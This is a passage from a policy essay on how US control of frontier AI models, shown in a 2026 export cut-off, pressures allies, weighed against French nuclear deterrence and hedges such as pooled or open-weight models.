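The evidence on motive mostly supports him. A government trying to coerce an ally normally has a target and a demand, and offers to stop if the ally gives in. Trump's Greenland tariffs fit this pattern, since he named eight countries and wanted Denmark to sell the island. The June order named no country and contained no demand of any foreign government. Lutnick lifted it without any concession from the allies, after Anthropic changed its filters and made promises to Washington.

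The order also seems to have been rushed. It came three days after the models' release and relied on a rule written for a different purpose. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The sudden ban on foreign customers also undercut the administration's own programme to promote exports of American AI. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, calls the administration's use of export controls "somewhat erratic".

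Reiners's account fits less well with the fact that Lutnick barred only foreigners from the models. Anthropic shut out Americans too because it could not tell them apart from foreigners. If the company had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept a model that the government considered too dangerous for Danes or Canadians, even though an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Reiners can reply that export law only lets officials restrict foreigners. That would explain the wording without any hostility to allies, but it also means that allies will be the first to lose access whenever officials use the same law.

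His argument about self-harm also depends on the cut-off being broad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns 60 from American customers and 40 from foreign ones, including 2 from Denmark. Cutting off everyone puts all 100 at risk, and cutting off only foreigners puts 40 at risk. Cutting off only Denmark costs 2, which a president might well accept during a dispute over Greenland. Lutnick's list of approved organisations was already a step from cutting off everyone towards a more selective cut-off. As companies get better at identifying their customers, a government can pressure an ally with less harm to its own firms.

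A more selective cut-off had already happened. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, and Khan reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email account. Microsoft at first told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It corrected this after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely. The case involved one official rather than a state, but it is better evidence of coercion than the June order because Washington was punishing a particular decision.

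Reiners has therefore probably explained why Lutnick acted, but the Europeans he criticises are right about what Washington can do. An ally has to plan mainly for that capability, because a hospital that loses its security software is no safer if officials acted in haste. Improvised decisions are also harder to predict than threats, which come with stated conditions.

The order is weaker evidence of what would happen if the United States had a decisive AI advantage, because allies had substitutes in June 2026. These included Chinese models that reportedly did most of what Fable 5 could do, according to the German Marshall Fund. The substitutes limited the harm and gave Washington a reason to relent, since every week of the ban encouraged customers to look elsewhere. Saif Khan, an expert on AI policy, expected much of the rest of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models at least slightly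 more, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Users can download these models and run them without the maker's continuing permission. If no other country's models came close to American ones, allies would have no close substitute and Washington could keep a ban in place for longer.

### The Pentagon's fear of its own supplier

The American government had itself objected to depending on Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the company had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company. Anthropic sued. Even so, its engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House.

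On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But in August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

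The ruling gives allies no legal rights because it concerns what the Pentagon may do about its own suppliers, but allies can still use its reasoning. If the US armed forces cannot safely rely on a model that its maker might alter or restrict, neither can a foreign ministry of defence, which has the additional problem that the American government can give the maker orders. A European official could cite the administration's own case when making this argument in Washington.

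The Pentagon can replace Anthropic with another American company that accepts its terms. An ally that did the same would escape Anthropic's policies but would still depend on Washington, as OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. To end that dependence, the ally would need a model that no American company or official could switch off.

The reasoning also shows only that a supplier's ability to interfere is a risk. How much a customer should pay to avoid that risk depends on how likely interference is and how much damage it would do. The Pentagon can insist on near-certainty that a supplier won't interfere because it fights wars and has several domestic suppliers. A tax office in Portugal that uses Claude to sort letters could reasonably accept the risk and keep a cheaper model as a backup.

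### The Europe 2031 scenario

The day before the order, a group of AI experts with ties to MIT, Google DeepMind and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, among others, published *Europe 2031*, a fictional account of the next five years. In it, a European civil servant cannot persuade her superiors to invest in AI quickly enough. Europe sinks into economic and political irrelevance, and by 2031 the EU is close to falling apart. *Europe 2031* recommends building data centres on a very large scale, with special zones and lighter regulation, so that Europe keeps its access to the best models and has the computing power to run them.

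The cut-off made the scenario one of the most discussed papers of the year within days, according to the Belgian writer Caudron, a critic of the scenario, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*. The order showed that access can disappear overnight, though access to Fable 5 returned within three weeks. This supports only a small part of the scenario's forecast and provides very little evidence about whether Europe will decline by 2031.

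Long scenarios also tend to seem more likely than they are, because each step follows naturally from the one before. If a scenario needs five developments, and each has a 70 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole scenario has only about a 17 per cent chance of coming true. Such an unlikely scenario can still be useful, as long as governments treat it as a danger to prepare for rather than a prediction.

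Caudron agrees with several of the recommendations but rejects the main one. European data centres would run on chips from the American company Nvidia and, for the best results, on American models. Building them faster would make Europe more dependent on the United States, whose laws would still apply to the American companies involved. The paper calls for guarantees of access, but Caudron thinks no one can give a reliable guarantee under those conditions. Chavez similarly argues, in discussing the EU's technology laws, that even a European-owned service may need American chips, software and updates.

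This is a serious objection, though data centres and models create different kinds of dependence. A chip already installed in France usually keeps working after Washington stops selling new ones, whereas a model that runs on an American company's computers can become unavailable in an evening, as Fable 5 did. Data centres would therefore give Europe some time to adapt, especially if it also had its own models to run on them.

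Caudron proposes instead that Europe leave the race for the most powerful models and concentrate on using adequate ones well. He compares the best models to a Ferrari in Paris, which doesn't help someone trying to organise the city's transport. He is probably right about translation and most office work, where last year's model is good enough.

He is less convincing on security. He argues that no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the whole world order, itself included. That may be true of an all-out attack, but a protector can apply much milder pressure. The Ferrari comparison also fails in cyber defence, where a slightly better model may find a flaw that an older one misses. An adequate model may not be enough for the defender if the attacker has a better one. ENISA had wanted Mythos for this kind of defensive work.

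## The French deterrent against an AI-dominant ally

### A deterrent aimed at no one

For most of the Cold War, French missiles plainly threatened the Soviet Union. In a defence white paper published three years after the Soviet collapse, the French government (1994) wrote that its forces had been organised for forty years largely to guard against the east, and declared that France had no designated adversary.

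The white paper had much in common with Ailleret's article. The government put national independence and vital interests first, looked 15 to 20 years ahead, and noted that engineers already had to start designing the weapons of 2005 to 2010. It still declined to name an enemy. But it did not share Ailleret's suspicion of the United States. It called the country the only military giant and thought American strength in computing, communications and intelligence gave it a form of leadership over the industrial nations. The government expected North America, Western Europe and the developed economies of Asia to compete hard without any risk of armed conflict.

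In 2009, the year France rejoined NATO's integrated command, Olivier Debouzy judged it very unlikely that France or Britain would use nuclear weapons without close coordination with the United States. Debouzy, a lawyer who had served on the committee for the 2008 defence white paper, proposed in *Nuclear deterrence* (2009) that the three governments draw up a confidential joint plan for such use. De Gaulle had asked Eisenhower for much the same thing in 1958.

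President Emmanuel Macron told officers in February 2020 that French nuclear forces were not directed at any particular country, a standard line in presidential speeches. He went further on 2 March 2026 at Île Longue, the submarine base near Brest. If France used its arsenal, Macron (2026) said in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, no state could escape it, "however powerful", and none would recover, "however vast". France alone would decide whether to fire, plan the use of its forces and define its vital interests. He thanked the Americans for their part in defending Europe since 1945 and said he expected it to continue. But he also mentioned the American missile-shield project, Golden Dome, alongside Chinese and Russian defences, and complained that allies had cancelled arms treaties affecting Europe without consulting the Europeans.

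The phrase "however powerful" fits the United States at least as well as Russia. Still, Macron named Russia and China as dangers and America as an ally, and said he had prepared his main proposal in full transparency with Washington. Under this proposal, which he called forward deterrence, allies would take part in French nuclear exercises, and France might temporarily send parts of its nuclear air force to their territory.

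A smaller change in the speech may have more to do with American pressure. Macron included France's overseas territories among its vital interests, which earlier presidential speeches had not done. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*, connects this with Chinese threats to territories such as New Caledonia and with the dispute over Greenland. Her reading is plausible, but it rests on a single word and the timing. American officials evidently did not feel threatened. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed a larger European contribution to nuclear deterrence but doubted that France could protect anyone but itself.

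### What the submarines can reach

France has four missile submarines and keeps at least one at sea at all times, according to the Ministère des Armées' June 2026 brochure, *La dissuasion nucléaire française*. Each submarine can carry 16 M51 missiles, according to Pulse's *France's Nuclear Capabilities*. The ministry puts the missile's range at about 10,000 km. Newsday gives an estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 km and notes that the exact figure is secret. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* gives a range of more than 9,000 km for the previous version, the M51.2.

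Washington is about 5,700 km from Île Longue, so on any of these figures a submarine could hit it from Brittany. Los Angeles is about 8,700 km away. If the true range is 8,000 km, the submarine would have to sail about 700 km closer, which takes less than two days at 10 knots. Moscow is about 2,900 km from the base. A single submarine near the French coast could therefore threaten Moscow and Washington at the same time, which *Le Redoutable* could not do in 1972.

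Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *French nuclear weapons*, estimated France's stockpile at about 290 warheads. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* assigns 240 of these to submarines and 50 to aircraft. The Arms Control Association lists 160 warheads on 32 M51.2 missiles, or five per missile, so a fully loaded submarine would carry about 80. In March, Macron ordered an increase in the stockpile and said that France would stop publishing numbers, so later estimates will be less certain.

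France now has the worldwide reach that Ailleret wanted, but it did not need an American target to justify the expense. Longer-range missiles give a submarine more ocean in which to hide from the Russian navy while it covers Russia, and concern about China is another reason for the range. The same missiles can also reach America, so Ailleret's successors need not choose between covering Moscow and reaching the whole world.

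### Would Washington believe a threat?

Gallois's inequality depends partly on the chance that a French president would give the order to fire. One way to think about that chance is to compare what France would lose by giving in with what it would lose by firing. Firing is the better choice only if

L > r × R

where L is the harm France suffers by giving in, r is the chance that the United States retaliates with nuclear weapons, and R is the harm of that retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 1,000, roughly the end of France as a nation. French doctrine allows a single nuclear warning shot before a full strike, and Washington might hold its fire after one. If r is then 0.5, a rational president would fire only to avoid a loss above 500.

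Debouzy called a weapon self-deterring when its owner knows in advance that he cannot use it, or can use it only with extreme consequences for himself. France is especially prone to this problem because it rejects graduated nuclear war and has no small weapons for small disputes. It could threaten a protector that had a decisive AI advantage, but the protector would ask what harm to France could be serious enough to justify carrying out the threat.

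Cutting off AI models would fall far short of 500. Even if French companies and hospitals depended on them far more than they did in June 2026, the damage would be gradual and the protector could reverse it in a day. A nuclear threat would also contradict French policy. The ministry rejects using nuclear weapons for intimidation or coercion and reserves them for extreme circumstances of self-defence. When Macron said in March that the deterrent would protect France from all blackmail, he was also speaking of extreme circumstances. An American official who withheld a model would have more reason to fear French customers switching suppliers than a nuclear threat.

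Economic coercion could hurt France much more. A state with a decisive AI advantage might control the software behind French banks, factories and payments, and could demand political concessions to keep it running. This is still the problem Perrin illustrated with Suez. The 1994 white paper mentioned threats to the economy, industry and culture but classed them separately from military ones. A president could try to erase that distinction during a severe crisis, but he would have to convince Washington that he preferred a nuclear exchange to a depression, and most French voters would presumably prefer the depression.

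Network intrusions range from reading a minister's email to shutting down the electricity grid in winter. The ministry says the deterrent guards against state aggression in any form, which leaves room for a nuclear response to the worst cases. But the president would need to know who was responsible. If French intelligence were 80 per cent sure that an attack came from the United States, a nuclear response would carry a one in five chance of killing people in a country that had not attacked France. A state far ahead in AI might also be good at making its attacks look like someone else's.

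France could more credibly threaten to respond to tampering with its nuclear forces than to a power cut, because it could lose the means to resist anything else. The ministry says that it protects its orders with hardened command centres and several independent, French-controlled communication systems. But France could only deter an intrusion it knew about, and a successful one might stay hidden until the president tried to give an order.

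Greenland offers some evidence about the seizure of an ally's territory. On 15 January 2026, as French soldiers arrived there, Macron (2026) said in *Discours du Président de la République à l’occasion des vœux aux Armées* that Europeans should be present wherever their interests were threatened, "without escalation" but uncompromising about sovereignty. He also complained that allies who had once seemed predictable were now causing a great deal of doubt. He did not mention nuclear weapons in connection with the island.

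Barone (2026), in *Macron's nuclear warning*, nevertheless read the speech as a possible nuclear signal to Washington, although he thought actual use extremely unlikely. He relied heavily on Macron's remarks about being ready to deter and needing to be feared to be free. In the published text, however, Macron spoke of readiness to deter after discussing the coalition supporting Ukraine, and of being feared when justifying a larger defence budget. France also kept its nuclear forces out of the dispute, at least in public, which counts against Barone's reading.

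Many people doubt that France would risk its own destruction for an ally, even against Russia. In the American newsletter article *Les Défis de la Dimension Européenne*, strategicsimplicity (2026) asks whether the French would fire their one warning shot on behalf of Poles, Greeks or Swedes. The article recalls the uproar of November 2025, when General Fabien Mandon, the chief of the French armed forces, told mayors that the country had to be prepared to lose its children. Politicians from the far left to the far right condemned him, even though he was talking about a conventional war. Macron ruled out any guarantee in the strict sense and called a rigid one imprudent because it would lower the threshold for nuclear war. Denmark joined forward deterrence in March, but it has even less reason to expect a French nuclear threat against Washington over Greenland.

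The last case is an attack on France itself. If the United States tried to occupy the country or destroy its cities, L would approach R, and a French president with little left to lose might well fire. A threat to retaliate would be believable, and French nuclear forces exist to make it. The threat would be less believable for a small overseas territory. Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, a group of French islands off Newfoundland, has about 6,000 inhabitants. Macron's speech put it among France's vital interests, but an American president might reasonably doubt that Paris would risk 68 million people to defend it.

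A protector with a decisive AI advantage would have little reason to attack mainland France, because it could probably get what it wanted through milder forms of pressure, such as a trade embargo. The deterrent therefore works best against the act that France has least reason to expect. It may still limit how far the other forms of pressure can go. If France resisted an embargo, both governments would know that the dispute was unlikely to end with foreign troops in Paris.

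### Why an ally is harder to threaten than an enemy

The United States knows the French force better than an enemy would. French engineers explained the M-4 missile to the Pentagon in the 1970s, partly to obtain the hints known as negative guidance. The M-4 has left service, but the allies still have ways to learn about its successors. To show how good its missile submarine crews are, the ministry notes that they train first on attack submarines, where they meet allies and competitors, who can judge their skill. Those encounters have also given the US Navy decades to study how French submariners operate.

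Forward deterrence will let more people see how the force works. British officials watched an exercise of the French strategic air forces for the first time in the winter of 2025–26, and Macron has offered Germany visits to strategic sites. Fayet notes that Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, which all joined the initiative, also host American nuclear weapons. Their officers work closely with the Pentagon, so France has to assume that some of what they learn will reach Washington. France guards its submarines' positions much more closely, and nothing in the proposal requires it to share them.

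France has reduced its dependence on American equipment. The air force once relied on American KC-135s to refuel its nuclear bombers, and now flies European Airbus tankers. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, stresses that French deterrence depends on no foreign power and that the warheads and their nuclear material are French. This is largely true of the weapons but less true of the equipment that supports them. The aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, which can launch nuclear-armed Rafales, uses American catapults. France stopped nuclear testing in 1996 and now relies on computer simulations to guarantee its warheads, which run on supercomputers with American-designed processors. An American embargo would gradually make the force harder to maintain and improve, but it would not disarm France.

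Intelligence is a more immediate weakness. France and Germany are developing JEWEL, a satellite and radar system to warn of missile attacks, but Fayet says it is in its infancy and doubts that it can provide an independent capability soon. Until then, France needs American satellites for much of its warning. A submarine at sea could retaliate even if France had no warning of an attack, but the bombers and the submarines in port might not get away in time. Macron said in January that France now supplied two thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, whereas a year earlier most of it had come from the Americans. If he is right, the French can replace a partner faster than many people expected, at least in a war they have followed closely for years.

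A protector can also apply pressure in small steps. In the example above, a rational president would fire only to avoid a loss of more than 500. Twenty demands that each caused France a loss of 30 would add up to 600, but none alone would justify a nuclear war. Abecassis (2026) describes how this might work in Greenland. Europeans, afraid that Washington would cut off Ukraine, only issue calming statements while the Americans take over the island's administration and security. The result is a de facto annexation, which might come through an ultimatum, a forced agreement or a show of strength.

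An enemy can use the same method, but an ally has an advantage because it already has bases, contracts and officials in the country it wants to control. Its next step therefore looks like ordinary alliance business. France's deliberate vagueness about its vital interests does little to prevent this. Macron said that French red lines were not legible and could not be. That uncertainty may make an enemy hesitate before a large attack, but a patient ally can take a small step, see that France doesn't respond, and take another.

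The most awkward obstacle is that threatening the United States with nuclear weapons would probably destroy the alliance France wanted to keep. Macron acknowledged in March that American nuclear weapons in NATO directly help to protect France. If he made such a threat, he could no longer count on that protection against Russia, and he would probably lose his new partners as well. When the Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments welcomed forward deterrence, they all emphasised that France was not trying to replace American nuclear protection. They had joined to strengthen their security against Russia, which a quarrel between two nuclear allies would weaken.

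A French government therefore has good reason to leave the threat unspoken, as Ailleret did, and Washington can work out the M51 missile's range without being told. But an unspoken threat is useful only if the other side already worries about it, and a protector that has shared secrets and exercises with France for decades may not see it as a potential attacker.

### Could AI make the force vulnerable?

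A decisive AI advantage might remove France's nuclear threat altogether. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a state with sole control of AI far beyond human ability might develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. For France the main danger is at sea. Navies already collect more sound recordings, satellite images and other data than people can study, and AI could search all of it at once for faint traces of a submarine, or direct thousands of underwater drones. France is more exposed than the larger powers because it often has only one missile submarine at sea, on a patrol of about 70 days, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *France's Nuclear Inventory* (2020). An attacker who found that submarine and struck the others in port would destroy most of the force. AI could also help intruders block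 the order to fire, or help a missile shield tell real warheads from decoys. Debouzy warned in 2009 that better missile defences would cause trouble for medium-sized nuclear powers long before they troubled the United States.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were more doubtful in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, an August 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that an attacker would need almost perfect confidence in destroying every weapon at once, which is very hard to get without a realistic test, and that the defender can use new technology too. The ocean also limits detection. If a sensor could hear a quiet submarine from 20 km away, covering the North Atlantic would take more than 30,000 of them, and better software cannot recover a sound that never reached a microphone. In June 2026 the French ministry went much further and wrote that "the sword will always prevail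 over the shield". No one can know that, and the ministry has an obvious interest in saying it. Macron justified his order for more warheads partly by the improvement of foreign defences, which suggests that the government is less sure than the ministry's statement implies. No state has publicly demonstrated that it can track French submarines reliably, but a navy that could would have good reason to keep it secret.

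### The case for keeping the hedge

The best defence of the French force starts from the premise that most of these points are correct. France can deter an American president from doing something extreme as long as the president cannot rule out losing a city, even if Washington does not believe that France would fire over a software licence.

That takes a surprisingly small chance of retaliation. Suppose that losing several large cities would cost the United States 10,000, and that it would gain 10 by attacking France. Suppose also that AI has reduced the chance that the submarine survives to 20 per cent, that its missiles have an even chance of getting through, and that the president has only a 5 per cent chance of giving the order. The chance of retaliation is then 0.5 per cent:

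0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005

The expected loss is 50, five times the gain. This is consistent with Gallois's argument, but it depends on the submarine's chance of survival. If that fell to 1 per cent, the expected loss would be 2.5, less than the gain, and the attack would be worthwhile.

The arithmetic of missile defence also favours France, up to a point. If a shield had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of a submarine's 80 warheads, independently of the others, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one got through. Even at 99 per cent, the chance would be 55 per cent. The defender does better by hitting the missiles before they release their warheads, because there are then only 16 targets. A 95 per cent shield would still leave a 56 per cent chance that at least one missile got through.

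These calculations assume that failures are independent, and AI might matter most by undermining that assumption. Every M51 of the same version has the same design, and all the submarines depend on orders from one president. If an AI system found a single flaw in the missile's guidance or in the communications, it could defeat all 80 warheads as easily as one. France's air-launched missiles give it some protection, because they fly a different path from the M51 and depend on different crews. But the aircraft that carry them would struggle to reach North America, so they add little against the United States.

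Another argument for the hedge, little changed since Ailleret, is that the submarines France is building now will probably serve until late in the century, and nobody knows which country will lead in AI then. Shipyard workers at Cherbourg have begun cutting steel for this next class. Macron expects the first, *L'Invincible*, to sail in 2036, and Fayet expects it in 2037.

France would also struggle to rebuild a force it had given up. It has irreversibly dismantled its plants for making weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, and makes new warheads with material recycled from old ones. The warheads also need tritium, a radioactive gas, which France has set up a national programme to keep producing, using a civilian power station at Civaux. If production stopped, half the remaining stock would decay every 12 years.

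France already pays for its deterrent because of Russia. Fayet estimates the annual cost at 6 to 7 billion euros, about 13 per cent of the defence budget. The ability to reach the United States adds almost nothing to that cost as long as no one mentions it. Such a cheap hedge can be worth having even against very unlikely dangers. The calculation would be different for a country such as Denmark, which would have to build a nuclear force from nothing and would probably face American pressure long before it had one.

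The long building time that justifies starting early also leaves France's submarines vulnerable to advances in AI. A submarine designed in the 2020s must stay hidden from the sensors of the 2060s, while the best AI models change every few months. If one country gained a decisive AI advantage before 2036, France would face it with the four submarines it has now. The government can change warheads, decoys and software faster than hulls, and its defence minister expects the additional warheads by about 2030. More warheads would help against better missile defences, but they would be lost if the Americans found and sank the submarine before it could fire.

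## Technological hedges and their price

The United States could put pressure on an ally by cutting off its access to AI models, including those its hospitals use. French missile submarines would not persuade an American president to restore that access, so an ally that fears this milder kind of pressure needs hedges it can use in an ordinary dispute. Most proposals for such hedges concern middle powers, meaning advanced economies without an AI industry to match the American or Chinese one.

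Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four routes. A country can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align itself with a superpower, share the work with other countries, or mix suppliers. Chatham House uses the term "hedging" only for mixing suppliers, but specialising and sharing can also help an ally do without its protector. The report describes alignment as a bet that one superpower will remain willing and able to provide access.

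The paper's advice on alignment, published in February 2026, was to seek formal agreements with access guarantees. That advice dated quickly, because the EU asked for such a guarantee during the June cut-off and did not get one. It may still suit countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which have enough money and energy to interest Washington.

### National and pooled models

An ally that trains a model and runs it on its own computers can keep using it whatever Washington decides, but getting the computers is difficult. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. The EU plans up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running models. The European Commission invited bids on 30 July 2026, offering up to €10 billion of public money and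 hoping to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Together, the public and private money would come to about $35 billion, or 5 per cent of what the five companies may spend in one year. The first gigafactories will probably not open before mid-2028.

Europe's existing machines are modest by comparison. Its most powerful public supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Jean Zay, France's national machine near Paris, gained nearly 1,500 Nvidia H100 chips in a 2025 expansion. France has also ordered a much larger computer, Alice Recoque, with processors from another American company, AMD. Mistral, the leading French AI company, announced in 2025 that it would install 18,000 Nvidia chips south of Paris. Brookings points out that Mistral also relies increasingly on Microsoft for financing and customers.

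French military AI operates on a smaller scale. The armed forces ministry created an AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024, with a budget of about €300 million a year. Its classified supercomputer, Asgard, came from the French company Orange and the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Asgard has no internet connection, so American officials could not switch it off remotely. But they could block the sale of its successor, as they did with computers in the 1960s.

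Brookings therefore proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool the expensive parts of AI development, such as data centres and large training runs, while each keeps control of how it uses the results. They would start with robots and industrial systems for hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care who controls the software and may pay more for a trusted supplier. Governments would commit part of their purchasing in advance. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so even a small share would exceed the gigafactory budget. The proposal is modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker, which had firm orders and a company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, a European cloud project without firm orders or a responsible company, never produced a competitor to the American companies.

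Brookings concedes two serious problems with this plan. Its suggested starting point, the Japanese project Noetra, will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still interfere with its computing supply. The plan would also need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European programmes can provide tens of billions. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, puts the cost of a shared frontier model at $500 billion. That would fund France's nuclear forces for more than 60 years, based on Fayet's estimate of French nuclear spending. guywj suggests that the coalition first try bargaining with the leverage it already has, because failing at that stage would cost much less.

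The United States would have years to respond before a pooled model was ready. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences and cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors, or use its security ties to discourage allies from joining. A coalition could prepare by stockpiling chips and making sure its software ran on several suppliers' machines, though both precautions would add to the cost.

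Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, thinks technological hedging is a mistake. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), he imagined forty governments each paying for a national champion to copy last year's breakthrough in a market too small to support it, while American companies invented the next product and kept the profits. He pointed out that the United States had no national maker of 5G network equipment, so it bought the equipment from trusted allies and concentrated on the software and cloud services that ran on it.

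Helberg is probably right that most national champions would lose money. But an old model can be a useful reserve even if it is a poor product. His 5G example also involves a much smaller risk, because the allies that sold the equipment could not coerce the United States. He published the essay on 23 June, while the order against Anthropic was still in force. Reiners objects that Helberg never addressed why Europeans want their own technology. In *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, Seth (2026) reports that Helberg later told the South China Morning Post that the curbs had been meant to keep infrastructure safe. His explanation gives allies no assurance about future orders.

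### Stockpiled open-weight models

An ally can get a reserve much sooner by downloading an open-weight model. The files cost little or nothing, and neither the maker nor a government can delete a copy that someone else keeps offline. This protects the ally against being cut off from other models, but only if it has enough computers to run its own copy.

The best open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. If each takes up half a byte, the files need

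3 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,500 gigabytes

A single copy of the model needs at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and eight would leave almost no memory for the work itself. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a group of 16 chips can serve 500 people at once, a country with a million simultaneous users would need 32,000 chips, more than JUPITER has.

Those computers would be hardest to find during a cut-off, when every other customer would be looking for them too. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, so other companies could soon provide the service, but only if they had spare chips.

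The best open-weight model is not always cheap to use either. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found that Moonshot charged as much for the model as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol, and half as much as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5.

An ally also has to connect the reserve to its own systems before needing it. DoorDash, an American delivery company, told congressional investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The company could switch away from most of its other Chinese models more easily. A ministry that had only stored the files might take just as long to put them to use, so it would need to run the reserve regularly, perhaps for a small part of its daily work.

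### How far behind is the reserve?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Other measures give similar results; Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January.

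Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The model did not get worse over the next 29 days, but its lag grew because no newer open-weight model replaced it at the top. A stockpiled copy likewise falls one day further behind each day until its owner finds a better one.

A gap of three months may also understate how much an ally depends on American models. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, which makes private tests more informative. The earlier analysis *How far behind are open models?* covered 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Raschka's comparison also covers only publicly available models. If American laboratories have better unreleased models, Washington may have access to abilities that allies cannot measure.

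The importance of a month depends on the speed of progress. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete about half the time. If the task length doubles every d months, a lag of g months leaves the closed models able to do tasks longer by a factor of

2^(g/d)

Mozilla found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months and that the ability of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, which puts closed models ahead by a factor of 1.74. If AI research sped up until ability doubled every month, the gap would grow to a factor of about 21 even if the lag stayed at 4.4 months. In Mozilla's data, however, open-weight models were improving faster than closed ones, doubling every 3.9 months.

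The gap between open-weight and closed models hardly matters for much ordinary work. Mozilla concludes that either kind can do jobs that take under eight hours, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, judged in August 2026 that the best open-weight models could do many of the same programming tasks as closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks, while closed laboratories may pull ahead by training on user feedback.

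The gap matters most against a rival with a better model. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this point in an interview with Tom Reed, asking what a state could do with a lead of two, three or six months "on all the secrets of the world". A translator with a slightly older model is only slightly less efficient, but a navy or an intelligence service might lose something in those months that it cannot recover.

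### The second dependence

An ally that replaces American models with Chinese ones may only become dependent on a different supplier. On 20 November 2026 two Republican chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a report on the danger of such dependence for the United States itself.

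They found Chinese open-weight models widely used in the American economy. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the developers, and IANS notes that spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely American companies use such models.

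The chairmen compare Chinese open-weight models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. They warn that removing the models later would take several years and cost billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). In its report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls the release of open weights a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and concludes that China has begun to profit from it.

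The comparison between Chinese AI models and Huawei equipment is only partly fair. A network needs spare parts and updates from its maker, whereas Airbnb could run its present copy of Qwen for years without contacting Alibaba, and Beijing could not withdraw it. But a Chinese model may contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss, which the chairmen count among the growing risks. A European power company that installed one as insurance against Washington might therefore give Beijing a way to interfere with its work.

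Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing new versions, which would leave an ally that had relied on free replacements with an ageing copy. The chairmen attribute much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models, for instance by training on their answers. If they are right, and American companies learn to prevent this, Chinese models may also improve more slowly just when an ally has turned to them. The chairmen have an interest in this explanation, because it makes Chinese progress look less impressive.

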